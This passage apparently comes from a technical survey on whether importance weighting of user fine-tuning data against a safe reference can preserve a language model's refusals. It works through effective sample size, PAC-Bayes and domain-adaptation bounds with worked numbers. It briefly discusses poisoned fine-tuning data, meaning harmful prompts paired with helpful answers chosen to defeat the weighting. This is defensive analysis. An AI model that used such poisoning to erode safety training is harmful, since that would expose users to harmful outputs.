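Even so, d2 does seem to indicate when weighting works. Cortes and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on points from one pair of bell curves (the source) and tested them on points from another (the target). Here d2 is finite only if the source curves are more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target curves. With importance weighting, the classifiers learned the task fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 their error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

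### Weights that are not the density ratio

Most of the methods in the previous section produce weights that aren't density ratios. Cortes and colleagues cover this case with a bound for any fixed positive weights u. It has the same n^(−3/8) margin, with the second moment of u in place of d2, plus a bias term:

| average over Q of (w − u) · loss |

This helps in deciding whether to cap the weights. Suppose the developer in the example caps them at 10, which lowers the weight of a refusal from 25 to 10. For one fixed model, the margin on the sampling error falls from 0.13 to 0.06. But if the model gets every refusal wrong, the capped loss understates its true loss by 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. In Cortes and colleagues' test, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each example its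 group's average weight worked better, and learning was faster than with the raw weights.

Errors in estimating the ratio add the same kind of bias. In the example, if we estimate the share of refusals in P from only 50 reference examples, the weighted loss can shift by 0.14 for a model that gets only the refusals wrong. That is about as much as the margin for a fixed model.

The weights u must also be fixed before the developer sees the sample. SEAL, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antibody compute weights from the losses or probabilities of a model training on the same user examples, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them.

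### Can compression or PAC-Bayes bounds repair this?

The term log|H| is the same for every candidate model. A bound can instead give simpler models a smaller penalty, as long as the developer sets the penalties before seeing the data. If a model's description is b bits long in a code chosen beforehand, its penalty is roughly b · log 2. The description only has to cover the change made by fine-tuning, because the original model existed before the user's data. In the example with 2% refusals, the margin stays below 1 for descriptions of up to about 130 bits.

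Ordinary fine-tuning is far above that. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes bounds of this type for models that classify a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. It first tests LoRA, a common method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adaptor. Even after compression, the adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails. The bound was vacuous in every case, even though this dataset has about 300,000 examples.

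Lamb and colleagues then made the adaptor much smaller. In the smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter judge, each of the 32 layers has one trainable number stored in 2 bits, and all layers share one 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. Adaptors in this family gave non-vacuous bounds even on a dataset of 792 examples. On BeaverTails, the bounds guaranteed error rates of at most 0.169 to 0.226, depending on the model. The measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with LoRA. However, these models were already capable safety judges, so they may have needed only a tiny adjustment.

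The approach can also work for models that write answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model first learned tasks such as mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning. A second copy of the model then learned to imitate the first through a much smaller update. This copy kept 84–97% of the first model's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of what the copy achieved. Standard LoRA again gave vacuous bounds. The datasets were large, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million examples.

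Tuning the prompt instead of the model's parameters also limits the choice, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that bounds for prompts can also be vacuous when data are scarce and the prior is uninformative.

None of this deals with the weights. Lamb and colleagues exclude distribution shift, and Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the domain changes unless labelled data from the new domain are available. In the table, the margin with 5,000 examples and an 80-bit adaptor is 0.16 without a shift and 0.74 with the example's weights. Reducing the weighted margin to 0.2 would take about 46,000 examples, and the 80-bit adaptor would still have to be able to learn the user's task.

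These compression bounds are based on PAC-Bayes theory, which also allows a more general complexity penalty. The developer fixes a prior, a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is small if the posterior stays close to the prior. The guarantee covers the average loss of models drawn from the posterior.

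Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, combined this theory with importance weights. For any γ between 0 and 1, their bound is

loss on P ≤ (1/γ) · weighted loss + M · (KL + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n)

The largest weight, M, multiplies the bound's complexity penalty, so a shift increases the already large penalty on a complex model. With M = 25, n = 5,000 and γ = 1/2, the bound is twice the weighted loss plus (KL + 3)/100. Once the KL divergence reaches 97, the second term alone is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous however low the weighted loss.

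Breitholtz and Johansson tested this bound and three others on images of digits and chest X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, with known weights of at most about 11 and no conditional shift, but all four bounds were still vacuous with an ordinary prior. To improve them, they trained the network briefly on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound on the rest. Much of the learning then happened before the prior was set, so the bound did not penalise it, and the importance-weighted bound became non-vacuous on both tasks. The networks were much smaller than language models.

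In 2026, Enabe and Provasi applied PAC-Bayes bounds to density ratios estimated by a neural network. Their bound on the loss on P includes a KL term and an error term for the estimated ratio, which the developer can't compute without knowing the true ratio. They tested the bound without the error term on six pairs of real datasets about bank customers and incomes. The classifiers had two hidden layers, and only the last layer was random, so the KL term covered only that layer. They capped the importance weights at 5.

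The median bound on the error rate was 0.298, low enough to be informative, but the bound held in all ten runs on only three of the six pairs. On the other three, where the share of positive labels differed between source and target, the actual error exceeded the bound in at least six of the ten runs. The KL term can make a bound non-vacuous without correcting for a failed assumption about the data.

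PAC-Bayes and compression can therefore give useful bounds when fine-tuning changes the model very little, or when most of the learning happens before the bound applies, but not for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Reweighting the data makes these requirements stricter.

### Which of the four guarantees this reaches

For a model fixed in advance, the bound gives guarantee (a), that the weighted loss is a good estimate of the loss on P. The margin of 0.13 in the example is wide but usable. But the fine-tuned model isn't fixed in advance, because the developer trained it on the same examples.

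The version of the bound for many models has the right form for guarantee (b), low loss on P for the model that training picks. If training reaches a low weighted loss, the bound limits the loss on P. That limit is vacuous for a network with millions of trained parameters, but it might not be for an update of about a hundred bits.

Guarantee (c), about refusals, needs a different loss. If P consists of harmful prompts and the loss is 1 when the model fails to refuse and 0 otherwise, the average loss on P is the rate of failed refusals, and the same theorems apply. To use them, the developer has to generate and judge the model's answers to the harmful prompts in the user data, and the example has only about 100 such prompts. The problem of many candidate models also remains.

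None of these theorems reaches guarantee (d), refusal of harmful prompts chosen by anyone, because they all bound an average over P.

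## How many examples still count after reweighting?

In the example with 2% refusals, weighting the 5,000 user examples widened the margin for one fixed model from 0.035 to 0.13. The developer still has 5,000 examples, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from a few hundred. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted set:

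ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Survey statisticians call this idea the design effect, and *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) cites Kish's 1965 work for it.

### From 5,000 examples to 392

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) repeats a derivation from a textbook by Owen. The derivation assumes that the losses are independent with the same variance σ², and treats the weights as fixed numbers. The weighted average Σ wᵢ lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while an unweighted average of k losses has variance σ²/k. These are equal when k = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which is the effective sample size (ESS). The ESS is n when all n examples have equal weight, and 1 when one example has all the weight.

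The link to d2 takes one more step. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n² gives

ESS = n · (average w)² / (average w²)

In a large sample the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches d2, so the ESS is roughly n/d2.

In the example, each of the 100 refusals has weight 25 and each of the other 4,900 examples has weight 0.51. Each group has a total weight of 2,500, so the weights sum to 5,000. The squared weights sum to 62,500 + 1,276 = 63,776, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 25,000,000/63,776, or 392. The main term of the covariate-shift bound, √(2 d2 log(1/δ)/n), equals √(2 log(1/δ)/ESS), so the developer gets about the same margin as with 392 unweighted examples.

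*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews a similar result for weights divided by their sum. For any fixed loss between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4 · d2/n. In the example, this limits the typical (root-mean-square) error to 0.10, compared with 0.03 without a shift.

The effective sample size (ESS) falls quickly as refusals become rarer in the user data. Throughout the table, there are 5,000 user examples and half of the reference is refusals.

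| Refusals in the user data | Expected number of refusals | Weight of a refusal | n/d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 500 | 5 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 100 | 25 | 392 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.02% | 1 | 2,500 | 4 |

When refusals are rare, the ESS is about four times their number, and adding other examples barely changes it. With 100 refusals and 4,900 other examples, the ESS is 392. Doubling the other examples would raise it only to 396, while doubling the refusals would raise it to 769.

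The number of relevant examples also depends on the question. Even with an ESS of 392, only 100 examples are relevant to how often a model fails on the refusals. Elvira and colleagues criticise the formula because it gives the same number for every quantity, though the same weights can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. They also compared the formula with the true ESS for pairs of bell curves. When the curves had different centres, the formula always overestimated the ESS, and by more the further apart the centres were. When the curves had different widths, it sometimes overestimated the ESS and sometimes underestimated it.

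### More features, fewer examples

So far the weights depend on one feature of each example, whether it is a refusal. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) studies what happens as the weights take more features into account. It first proves that, if d2 is finite, the ESS as a fraction of n converges to exp(−D2). Here D2 = log d2 is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how much P and Q differ. In the example D2 is 2.55, and exp(−2.55) is about 0.078, or an ESS of 392 out of 5,000.

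In their restatement of the bound for unbounded weights, the margin is proportional to 1/√(ESS fraction) and shrinks like n^(−3/8), where n is the number of examples. If the ESS fraction halves, the developer needs about 2.5 times as many examples to get the same margin.

Their central result is that adding a feature can never raise the limiting ESS fraction. Suppose the weights in the example also depend on the topic of a refusal. In the user data, 90 of the 100 refusals are about breaking into email accounts and 10 are about weapons, while in the reference the proportions are reversed. An email refusal then has a weight of 2.8 and a weapons refusal a weight of 225. The average weight of a refusal is still 25, but the average of the squared weights is much larger, so the ESS falls from 392 to 49. The ESS falls whenever a new feature splits a group into parts with different weights, because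 the average of the squared weights then exceeds the square of the average weight.

Small differences between P and Q across many features can together make the ESS fraction tiny. Maia Polo and Vicente worked out the case where d independent features each follow a bell curve whose centre differs between P and Q by λ standard deviations. The ESS fraction is then exp(−dλ²). For one feature shifted by 0.05, this is 0.9975, so nearly all the examples still count. But if the 4,096 entries of a Llama model's hidden state were independent and each shifted by 0.05, the fraction would be about 1 in 28,000, and 5,000 examples would count as less than one.

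Maia Polo and Vicente also simulated this case with decision trees, giving them the true weights and a million training examples. Only the first feature affected the correct answer, and decision trees are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant features. The test error still rose as the number of features grew.

### Whole texts

Weights vary especially widely for text, because the weight of an answer of T tokens is a product of T ratios, one for each token given the text before it. *VESPO* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning the variance of such a product grows exponentially with T.

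Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that about exp(KL) examples from Q are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, if log w stays close to its average under P. That average is KL, the KL divergence of P from Q.

About exp(KL) examples are necessary because high-weight texts are rare in the user data. The weights average 1 over Q, so at most a fraction 1/a of the user data can have a weight above a. If most of P consists of texts with weights near exp(KL), these texts make up at most about one in exp(KL) of the user data, and a sample much smaller than exp(KL) will almost certainly contain none of them.

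Suppose the reference answers are 200 tokens long and the average log-ratio is 0.1 nats (natural-log units) per token, so each token is typically about 11% more probable under P than under Q. The KL divergence is then 20 nats, and the requirement is about exp(20), or 485 million examples. It would be about 22,000 for 100-token answers and about 150 for 50-token answers.

Chatterjee and Diaconis call this threshold a cut-off on the logarithmic scale, so it can be quite blurred in ordinary numbers. If log w follows a bell curve under P, its variance must be twice its mean for the probabilities under Q to sum to 1. In the 200-token case, its standard deviation is therefore 6.3 nats, which blurs the threshold by a factor of more than 500 in each direction. Even with that much blurring, a dataset of 5,000 is far below the threshold. By the counting argument, such a dataset has at most a 0.3% chance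 of containing any text with a weight above 1.56 million, but texts with weights that large make up 82% of P.

In the bell-curve case, d2 is exp(40), so by n/d2 the required sample is far larger than exp(20). Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simpler example of this gap. Let Q be 100 tosses of a fair coin and P be 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Then d2 is about 2.8 million, but exp(KL) is only about 3,700. d2 is so large because of a few enormous weights on outcomes that have little probability even under P. The ESS formula can therefore greatly overstate the typical error. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that a sample size of order d2 is necessary if the weights themselves, and not just their logarithms, stay fairly close to their average under P.

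No one knows the KL divergence between a real safe reference and real user data. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) points out that, in general, nobody can estimate a divergence when the density of the data distribution is unknown. But it does support the assumption that the divergence grows with length, since the divergence between the data and the trained models rose in proportion to sequence length in a graph reasoning task.

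Importance weights are also used in asynchronous reinforcement learning for language models, where one copy of a model writes answers, another trains on them, and the weights correct for the difference between the two. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with the writing copy up to ten updates behind. Even with the weights capped at 8, the ESS fell first, then the two copies diverged sharply and accuracy dropped. Two versions of one model a few updates apart are probably much more alike than a user's data and a set of refusals.

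### When harmful answers are rare

An error of 0.01 is small for an average loss, but it is useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.001. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore proved a separate theorem for rare events. To estimate the probability of an event A under P to within a small percentage of its true value, the developer needs about exp(KL_A) examples, where KL_A is the divergence from Q of P restricted to A. As before, log w has to stay close to its average within A. The requirement can also be written as

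n ≈ exp(average of log w over A) / P(A)

Let A be the prompts that a fixed model answers harmfully, and suppose they make up 0.1% of the reference distribution. If each has a weight of 25, the formula gives 25/0.001 = 25,000 examples, because only one in 25,000 prompts in the user data is in A. A developer with 5,000 examples has an 82% chance of seeing none, in which case the estimated failure rate is zero. If exactly one appears, the estimate is 25/5,000 = 0.5%, five times the true rate.

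If the weight is e^20 (20 nats) instead of 25, the number of examples required rises to 485 billion. The number falls when the user data contain more of these prompts than the reference does, because the weights are then below 1. A dataset with many harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, could therefore be better for measuring rare failures than an equally large sample from the reference.

### How a high ESS can hide missing examples

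A developer can compute the ESS only from the examples in the sample. In the last row of the earlier table, refusals make up 0.02% of the user data, and n/d2 is 4. A sample of 5,000 has a 37% chance of containing no refusals, in which case all the weights are equal and the ESS is 5,000. If a single refusal appears, the ESS drops to 4. The ESS is therefore highest exactly when the sample contains no information about half of the reference.

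In this case, the developer can detect the missing refusals by averaging the weights. True density ratios should average about 1, but in the sample without refusals they average 0.5. This check requires weights on the correct scale, so it doesn't work once the developer has divided them by their sum.

Chatterjee and Diaconis found a similar problem with the most common test of whether a weighted estimate has settled, which is to estimate its variance from the same sample. They proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimate will very probably pass the test, however different P and Q are. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but the problem also appears at ordinary sizes. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million draws, even when the actual error was large.

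They suggest instead trusting the estimate when the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. This did much better in the coin example. But they also give a case where it fails, which is nearly the same as the refusal case above. One outcome has just over half the probability under P but is only one of N equally likely outcomes under Q. Until that outcome is sampled, every weight is the same, so the largest share can fall below the threshold even though the sample misses more than half of P.

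*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a general reason for these failures. The KL divergence of a weighted set of n examples from the unweighted set is at most log n, reached when one example has all the weight. For 5,000 examples, the limit is 8.5 nats. If the reference is 20 nats away from the distribution the examples were drawn from, no weighting of them can reproduce that distance. A divergence calculated from the normalised weights won't show the shortfall, because it can't exceed 8.5 nats either.

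Other versions of the ESS have the same weakness. Sanz-Alonso proposes one based on the KL divergence, and another common version divides 1 by the largest normalised weight. For the example with 2% refusals, they give 1,400 and 200, compared with 392 for the usual formula. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) tested such measures on a target with five separate peaks. The usual ESS was 79% of the sample size when the samples covered all five peaks, and still 73% when they all came from around one. The version based on the largest weight was higher when the samples came from around one peak (54%) than when they covered all five (20%).

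Resampling can also hide the loss. Elvira and colleagues note that if a developer draws a new set of examples in proportion to the weights and then weights them equally, the formula returns the full sample size, even if the new set consists of copies of one example.

### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is capping the weights, also called clipping or truncation. The table applies different caps to the example with 2% refusals.

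| Largest weight allowed | ESS | Refusals' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 392 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,086 | 29% |
| 5 | 2,384 | 17% |
| 1 | 4,915 | 4% |

The ESS rises because the weighted data move back towards the user data. A cap of 10 makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes a distribution with 29% refusals instead of 50%.

Whether capping is worth the bias depends on why the largest weights are large. Cortes and colleagues used exact weights, and their results only got worse once the cap reached the largest 1% of the weights. They expect capping to help more when the large weights come from estimation errors. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats a mild bias as harmless compared with the variance it removes. That paper aims to teach a model to give on its first attempt the answers it gives after feedback.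 The bias is harder to dismiss in safety reweighting, because it affects the refusals.

A gentler method, which worked better in the same test, is to average the weights within groups of similarly weighted examples. Cortes and colleagues use quantiles, or groups of equal size, and chose the number of groups by testing each option on held-out data (cross-validation). With one example per group, this is ordinary importance weighting, and with a single group, it is no weighting. Unlike a cap, averaging leaves the total weight unchanged, but it moves weight between the examples in a group. With ten groups of 500 in the example, the top group contains all 100 refusals and 400 other examples, and all 500 get a weight of 5.4. The ESS rises to about 1,580, but the refusals' share of the weight falls to 11%, and the 400 other examples count ten times as much as they should.

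Normalising the weights doesn't change the ESS, because the formula gives the same result when every weight is multiplied by the same number. It introduces a bias that shrinks like 1/n, and it doesn't avoid the exp(KL) requirement, which Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved for normalised weights. Cortes and colleagues describe what happens when two bell curves of equal width are too far apart for the sample size. The raw weights are all close to zero, so the estimated probabilities of any event and its opposite are both close to zero. After normalising, the two estimates add up to 1, but a single example has most of the weight.

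For texts, a developer can also weight each example by the geometric mean of its token ratios. *VESPO* points out that this introduces a bias that depends on length. If the average log-ratio is 0.1 nats per token, the true weight is 7.4 for a 20-token answer and 485 million for a 200-token answer. The geometric mean gives both a weight of 1.1.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) smooths the largest weights instead of cutting them off, and uses a number called k̂ to estimate how heavy the tail of the weights is. When k̂ is above 1/2, the estimated tail is so heavy that the variance of the weights is infinite, and the paper considers the ESS unreliable. k̂ is useful here because the ESS is always at least 1 and so can't reveal an infinite variance, as Elvira and colleagues note. But k̂ is also computed from the sampled weights, so it can't detect a type of example that the sample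 doesn't contain.

Huang and colleagues leave the weights alone and adjust the learning rate. They multiply it by the square root of the ratio between the ESS fraction and its normal value, so the model takes smaller steps when a few examples dominate. Together with a second change that reduces the variance, this kept training stable even when the copy of the model that writes the training text was 128 updates behind. In fine-tuning, smaller steps could limit the damage from a few dominant examples, but they can't supply refusals that the data lack.

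### A ratio of features is not a ratio of texts

The remaining option is to compute the ratio from a few features, which can raise the ESS by a large factor. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this on ten public datasets. They added random noise features until each dataset had at least 32 features, and created shifts that pushed the ESS below 1% of the sample size. They selected the features most informative about the correct answer, usually fewer than 15, and estimated the weights from those alone. Decision trees trained this way did better than unweighted trees and trees with weights estimated from all the features. They often beat trees with the true weights by a large margin.

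The test favoured feature selection, since dropping pure noise loses no information. Maia Polo and Vicente also kept only the 75 simulations, out of 7,200, in which the shift had hurt ordinary training most. They warn that reducing the number of features can discard useful information, and that covariate shift may no longer hold for the features that remain.

With weights based on a feature z, the weighted loss estimates

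Σ P(z) · (average loss under Q among examples with feature z)

After reweighting, the features occur as often as in the reference, but the examples within each group still come from the user data. The reweighted loss equals the loss on P only if the average loss in each group is the same under P and Q.

Weights with a higher ESS can give a much less accurate estimate of the loss. Suppose a model handles every example correctly except requests about weapons, all of which it complies with. These requests make up 45% of the reference, so the model's true loss on P is 0.45. If the weights depend only on whether an example is a refusal, each of the 10 weapons examples in the user data has a weight of 25, and the weighted loss is 250/5,000 = 0.05. Weights that also depend on the topic would give the correct 0.45, but their ESS would be 49, compared with 392 for the refusal-only weights.

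## Do the bound's conditions hold for refusals?

In the example with 2% refusals, uneven weights made the covariate-shift bound weak, but it still held. With other data the bound can fail, because its proof relies on conditions that the data may not meet. Maia Polo and Vicente list the main conditions: everything that can occur under the safe reference P must also be possible in the user data Q, the same input must have the same distribution of outputs in both, the examples must be independent draws, and the loss must lie between 0 and 1.

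### Maths problems contain no refusals

Suppose the user data are 5,000 maths problems with solutions, while the reference is half maths problems and half refusals of harmful requests. A maths problem has a density ratio of 0.5/1 = 0.5. A refusal's ratio would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, but the developer never has to compute it because the user data contain no refusals. The procedure runs without an error and gives every example a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are all equal, training picks the same lowest-loss model as it would without them.

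*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss estimates only the part of the loss on P that comes from examples that can occur in the user data. The average weighted loss is therefore too low for every possible model, as long as every example has a loss above zero, which the paper assumes for log loss. If P is half maths problems and half refusals, a model with a loss of 0.2 on maths and 3.0 on refusals has a loss of 1.6 on P, but its weighted loss is close to 0.1 however many maths problems the developer collects. If P contains only refusals, every weight is zero and so is every model's weighted loss.

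An estimate that is too low can still favour the right model, as Fang and colleagues show with four squares of points in a two-by-two grid. A classifier has to learn the colour of each square from training data that cover only the two on the left. If each square on the right has the same colour as its neighbour, a simple classifier extends the pattern and gets everything right. If the colours on the right are swapped, the same classifier is wrong half the time. The training data and the weights are identical in both cases. Similarly, weighted maths data can't determine how a model responds to harmful prompts. That depends on how the model generalises and what it did before fine-tuning.

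Theorems designed for neural networks have the same limitation. The bound in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) assumes that P and Q have the same support, meaning that exactly the same inputs are possible under both. Refusals must also be more than barely possible in the user data, so *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses the stricter condition that every input possible under P has at least some minimum density ε under Q. When ε is small, the weighted estimate has a high variance.

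When the weights are estimated, a very small overlap between source and target can be worse than none. *Mandoline* (2021) explains that if a logistic regression classifier estimates the weights and only a few source examples fall inside the target's support, those examples get very high weights and the effective sample size drops. If there is no overlap at all, suitable regularisation keeps the weights bounded, and the normalised estimate can still work well. But if the source data is maths problems and the target is refusals, bounded weights would only produce a stable estimate of the loss on maths.

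General instruction data are more promising, because they often contain refusals. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) annotated more than 8,600 instances from public datasets for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used 16 categories of refusal, some for requests that a model should not fulfil and others for requests that it cannot fulfil. An assistant that can't look up today's weather may refuse in nearly the same words as one that won't explain how to build a weapon. If the weights depend only on the wording of the refusal, the weather example gets a high weight even though it contains nothing about weapons.

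The direct repair is to add the missing examples. Fang and colleagues write the loss on P as

loss on P = α · (weighted loss for the shared part) + (1 − α) · (loss on the missing part)

where α is the share of P that can occur in the user data. In the maths example this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.6, which is correct. The second term uses reference examples directly, so this is mixing and not only reweighting. Adding 500 refusals to the 5,000 maths problems would also make ordinary weights usable, with a weight of 5.5 for each refusal.

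Fang and colleagues look only at the inputs when deciding which reference examples are missing from the training data. They acknowledge that this would miss a change in the possible outputs for an input if the set of inputs stayed the same, but they consider such changes very rare. This is the change to expect in poisoned fine-tuning data, where someone has paired harmful prompts with helpful answers.

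### When the same prompt has two answers

A conditional shift is a difference in the outputs paired with the same input. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a dataset that illustrates this. Its 18,106 samples pair unsafe questions and harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset with safe answers to the same questions, generated by a safety-trained Llama 2 model. If a developer used the harmful answers as user data and the safe ones as the reference, both sets would contain the same prompts. Every weight based on prompts alone would then be 1, even though each prompt has a harmful answer in one set and a safe answer in the other.

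Prompt-based weights can also make matters worse. Suppose there are only two prompts, a maths problem and a request for help breaking into an email account. In the user data, 90% of examples are the maths problem with its solution, 8% are the harmful prompt with a helpful answer, and 2% are the harmful prompt with a refusal. The reference is half maths and half refusals.

| Example | Share of user data | Share of reference | Weight from prompt | Share after weighting | Weight from pair | Share after weighting |
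|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, solved | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 50% | 0.56 | 50% |
| Harmful, answered | 8% | 0% | 5 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Harmful, refused | 2% | 50% | 5 | 10% | 25 | 50% |

The harmful prompt is five times as common in the reference as in the user data, so prompt-based weights raise harmful answers from 8% to 40% of the data.

One model answers everything, and another solves the maths problem but refuses the harmful request. The loss is 1 when a model's choice to answer or refuse differs from the data, and 0 otherwise. Without weights, the average loss is 0.02 for the model that answers everything and 0.08 for the model that refuses. Prompt-based weights raise these losses to 0.10 and 0.40, which widens the wrong model's advantage. Weights based on prompt-answer pairs give 0.50 and 0, the correct losses on P.

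A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem. A model that can divide its probability between answering and refusing fits the data best by answering the harmful prompt 80% of the time. Prompt-based weights don't change this, because they give both kinds of reply the same weight. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (Gogolashvili, 2023) finds a similar limit for kernel regression. If the class of models is large enough to contain the true function, the bias from using the wrong weights disappears under covariate shift, but not when the shift changes the average output for a given input.

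Pair-based weights work here only because the user data includes the 2% of refusals. Without them, every example with the harmful prompt would get a weight of zero. That would remove the poison, but both models would have a weighted loss of zero, so the loss would not favor the one that refuses. The support condition therefore also fails when the user data and the reference distribution share no answers to a prompt.

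Some real datasets contain more than one answer to a prompt. In the smaller release described in *BeaverTails* (2023), three quarters of the 7,774 prompts have three different answers, and 43% of all the prompt-answer pairs are labelled safe. Safe references aren't uniform either, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) finds both refusals and safe completions in a widely used safe dataset of 2,483 pairs. Conditional shift can occur without an attacker, because honest people can disagree about a borderline request. Von Recum and colleagues point out that judgements about what a model should refuse vary with culture, law and personal views.

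### What happens when no single model suits both datasets

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution in order to perform well on another. One of its best-known results allows the two distributions to disagree about the right output. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider models that give yes-or-no outputs, such as whether to refuse. Apart from sampling error, their bound for a model h is

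error of h on P ≤ error of h on Q + divergence + λ

Two candidate models may disagree at different rates on inputs from P and inputs from Q. The divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of candidates, and it depends only on the inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single candidate can achieve.

The proof compares h with the candidate that achieves λ, called h*:

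1. The error of h on P is at most the error of h* on P plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on P.
2. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on Q plus the divergence.
3. Their disagreement rate on Q is at most the error of h on Q plus the error of h* on Q.

λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two datasets. If λ is large, even h*, the best compromise, has a high error on at least one of them, so a low error on the user data is no longer good evidence of a low error on the reference data.

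In the two-prompt example, the bound for the model that answers everything shows what each kind of weight does.

| Weights | Error on weighted user data | Divergence | λ | Bound on error under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| From prompts | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| From pairs | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bound is always 0.50, which is also the model's true error on P. Prompt-based weights remove the divergence, so the two sets of prompts match. But λ rises from 0.08 to 0.40, because the harmful prompt is now common in both datasets and their responses to it usually differ. A developer who checked only whether the prompts matched would think the weighting had worked. With pair-based weights, the developer can see the failure in the weighted error.

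Estimating λ requires correct answers for both datasets. A safe reference supplies them, so the developer could look for a single model that fits both. Ben-David and colleagues expect the two labelling rules to differ little in practice, which is reasonable for ordinary changes of topic but not for poisoned data. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds an error term that grows with model complexity. With 5,000 prompts from each distribution and 95% confidence, that term alone exceeds 1 once the VC dimension reaches 17, so the bound is vacuous for a large network.

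A small λ is still necessary under covariate shift, where the correct answer to each prompt is the same in both datasets. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this for a learner with labelled examples from Q and unlabelled inputs from P. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning. If either condition is missing, then even under covariate shift, for any learning method and any sample sizes, there are distributions on which the learned model is wrong on at least half of P, with probability at least one half.

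The proof uses two possible worlds. In one, the right response to every harmful prompt in P is a refusal, and in the other it is an answer. If the labelled data include none of these prompts, the data are the same in both worlds and can't be used to tell them apart. Any model's error rates on these prompts in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

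Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it applies only to inputs that can occur in both datasets. In one of the paper's examples, the source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The assumption holds because no point occurs in both, yet a model that fits the source perfectly can be wrong on nearly all of the target. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so a harmful answer in the user data may never conflict with a refusal of the same prompt in the reference data. A model can still learn from that answer and respond harmfully to similar prompts.

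Another pair of examples shows how unpredictable prompt-based weighting can be. Prompts are ordered by apparent risk, and the model can only choose a cutoff, answering everything below it and refusing everything above. In the user data, the riskiest 5% of prompts have helpful answers, the next 10% have refusals, and the rest have answers. Ordinary training makes the fewest mistakes by refusing the riskiest 15%. The reference contains only prompts from the riskiest 5%, so with prompt-based weights the model trains only on those prompts and learns to answer them. This reduces the error on P from 100% to zero if the reference also answers them, but raises it from zero to 100% if the reference refuses them. The user data and the reference prompts are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

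Ben-David and colleagues prove these results only for learners that see no correct answers from P. A developer whose safe reference includes replies has some correct answers, and the impossibility result doesn't apply to methods that use them. Weights based on prompts alone are computed without those replies.

### Independent draws and bounded losses

User data are rarely independent draws. The 333,963 annotated pairs in the larger release of BeaverTails, for example, include only 99,734 different pairs and 16,851 different prompts. If a model's errors depend mainly on the prompt, a margin calculated from the full number of pairs is about 4.5 times too narrow. Fixed proportions are less of a problem, because a dataset with exactly 4,500 random maths examples and 500 random harmful ones gives averages that vary no more than those from a random mixture.

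Poisoning is a more serious problem because an attacker can choose the examples after studying the weighting method. The bound relies on Bernstein's inequality, which doesn't apply to a sample that someone picked to mislead.

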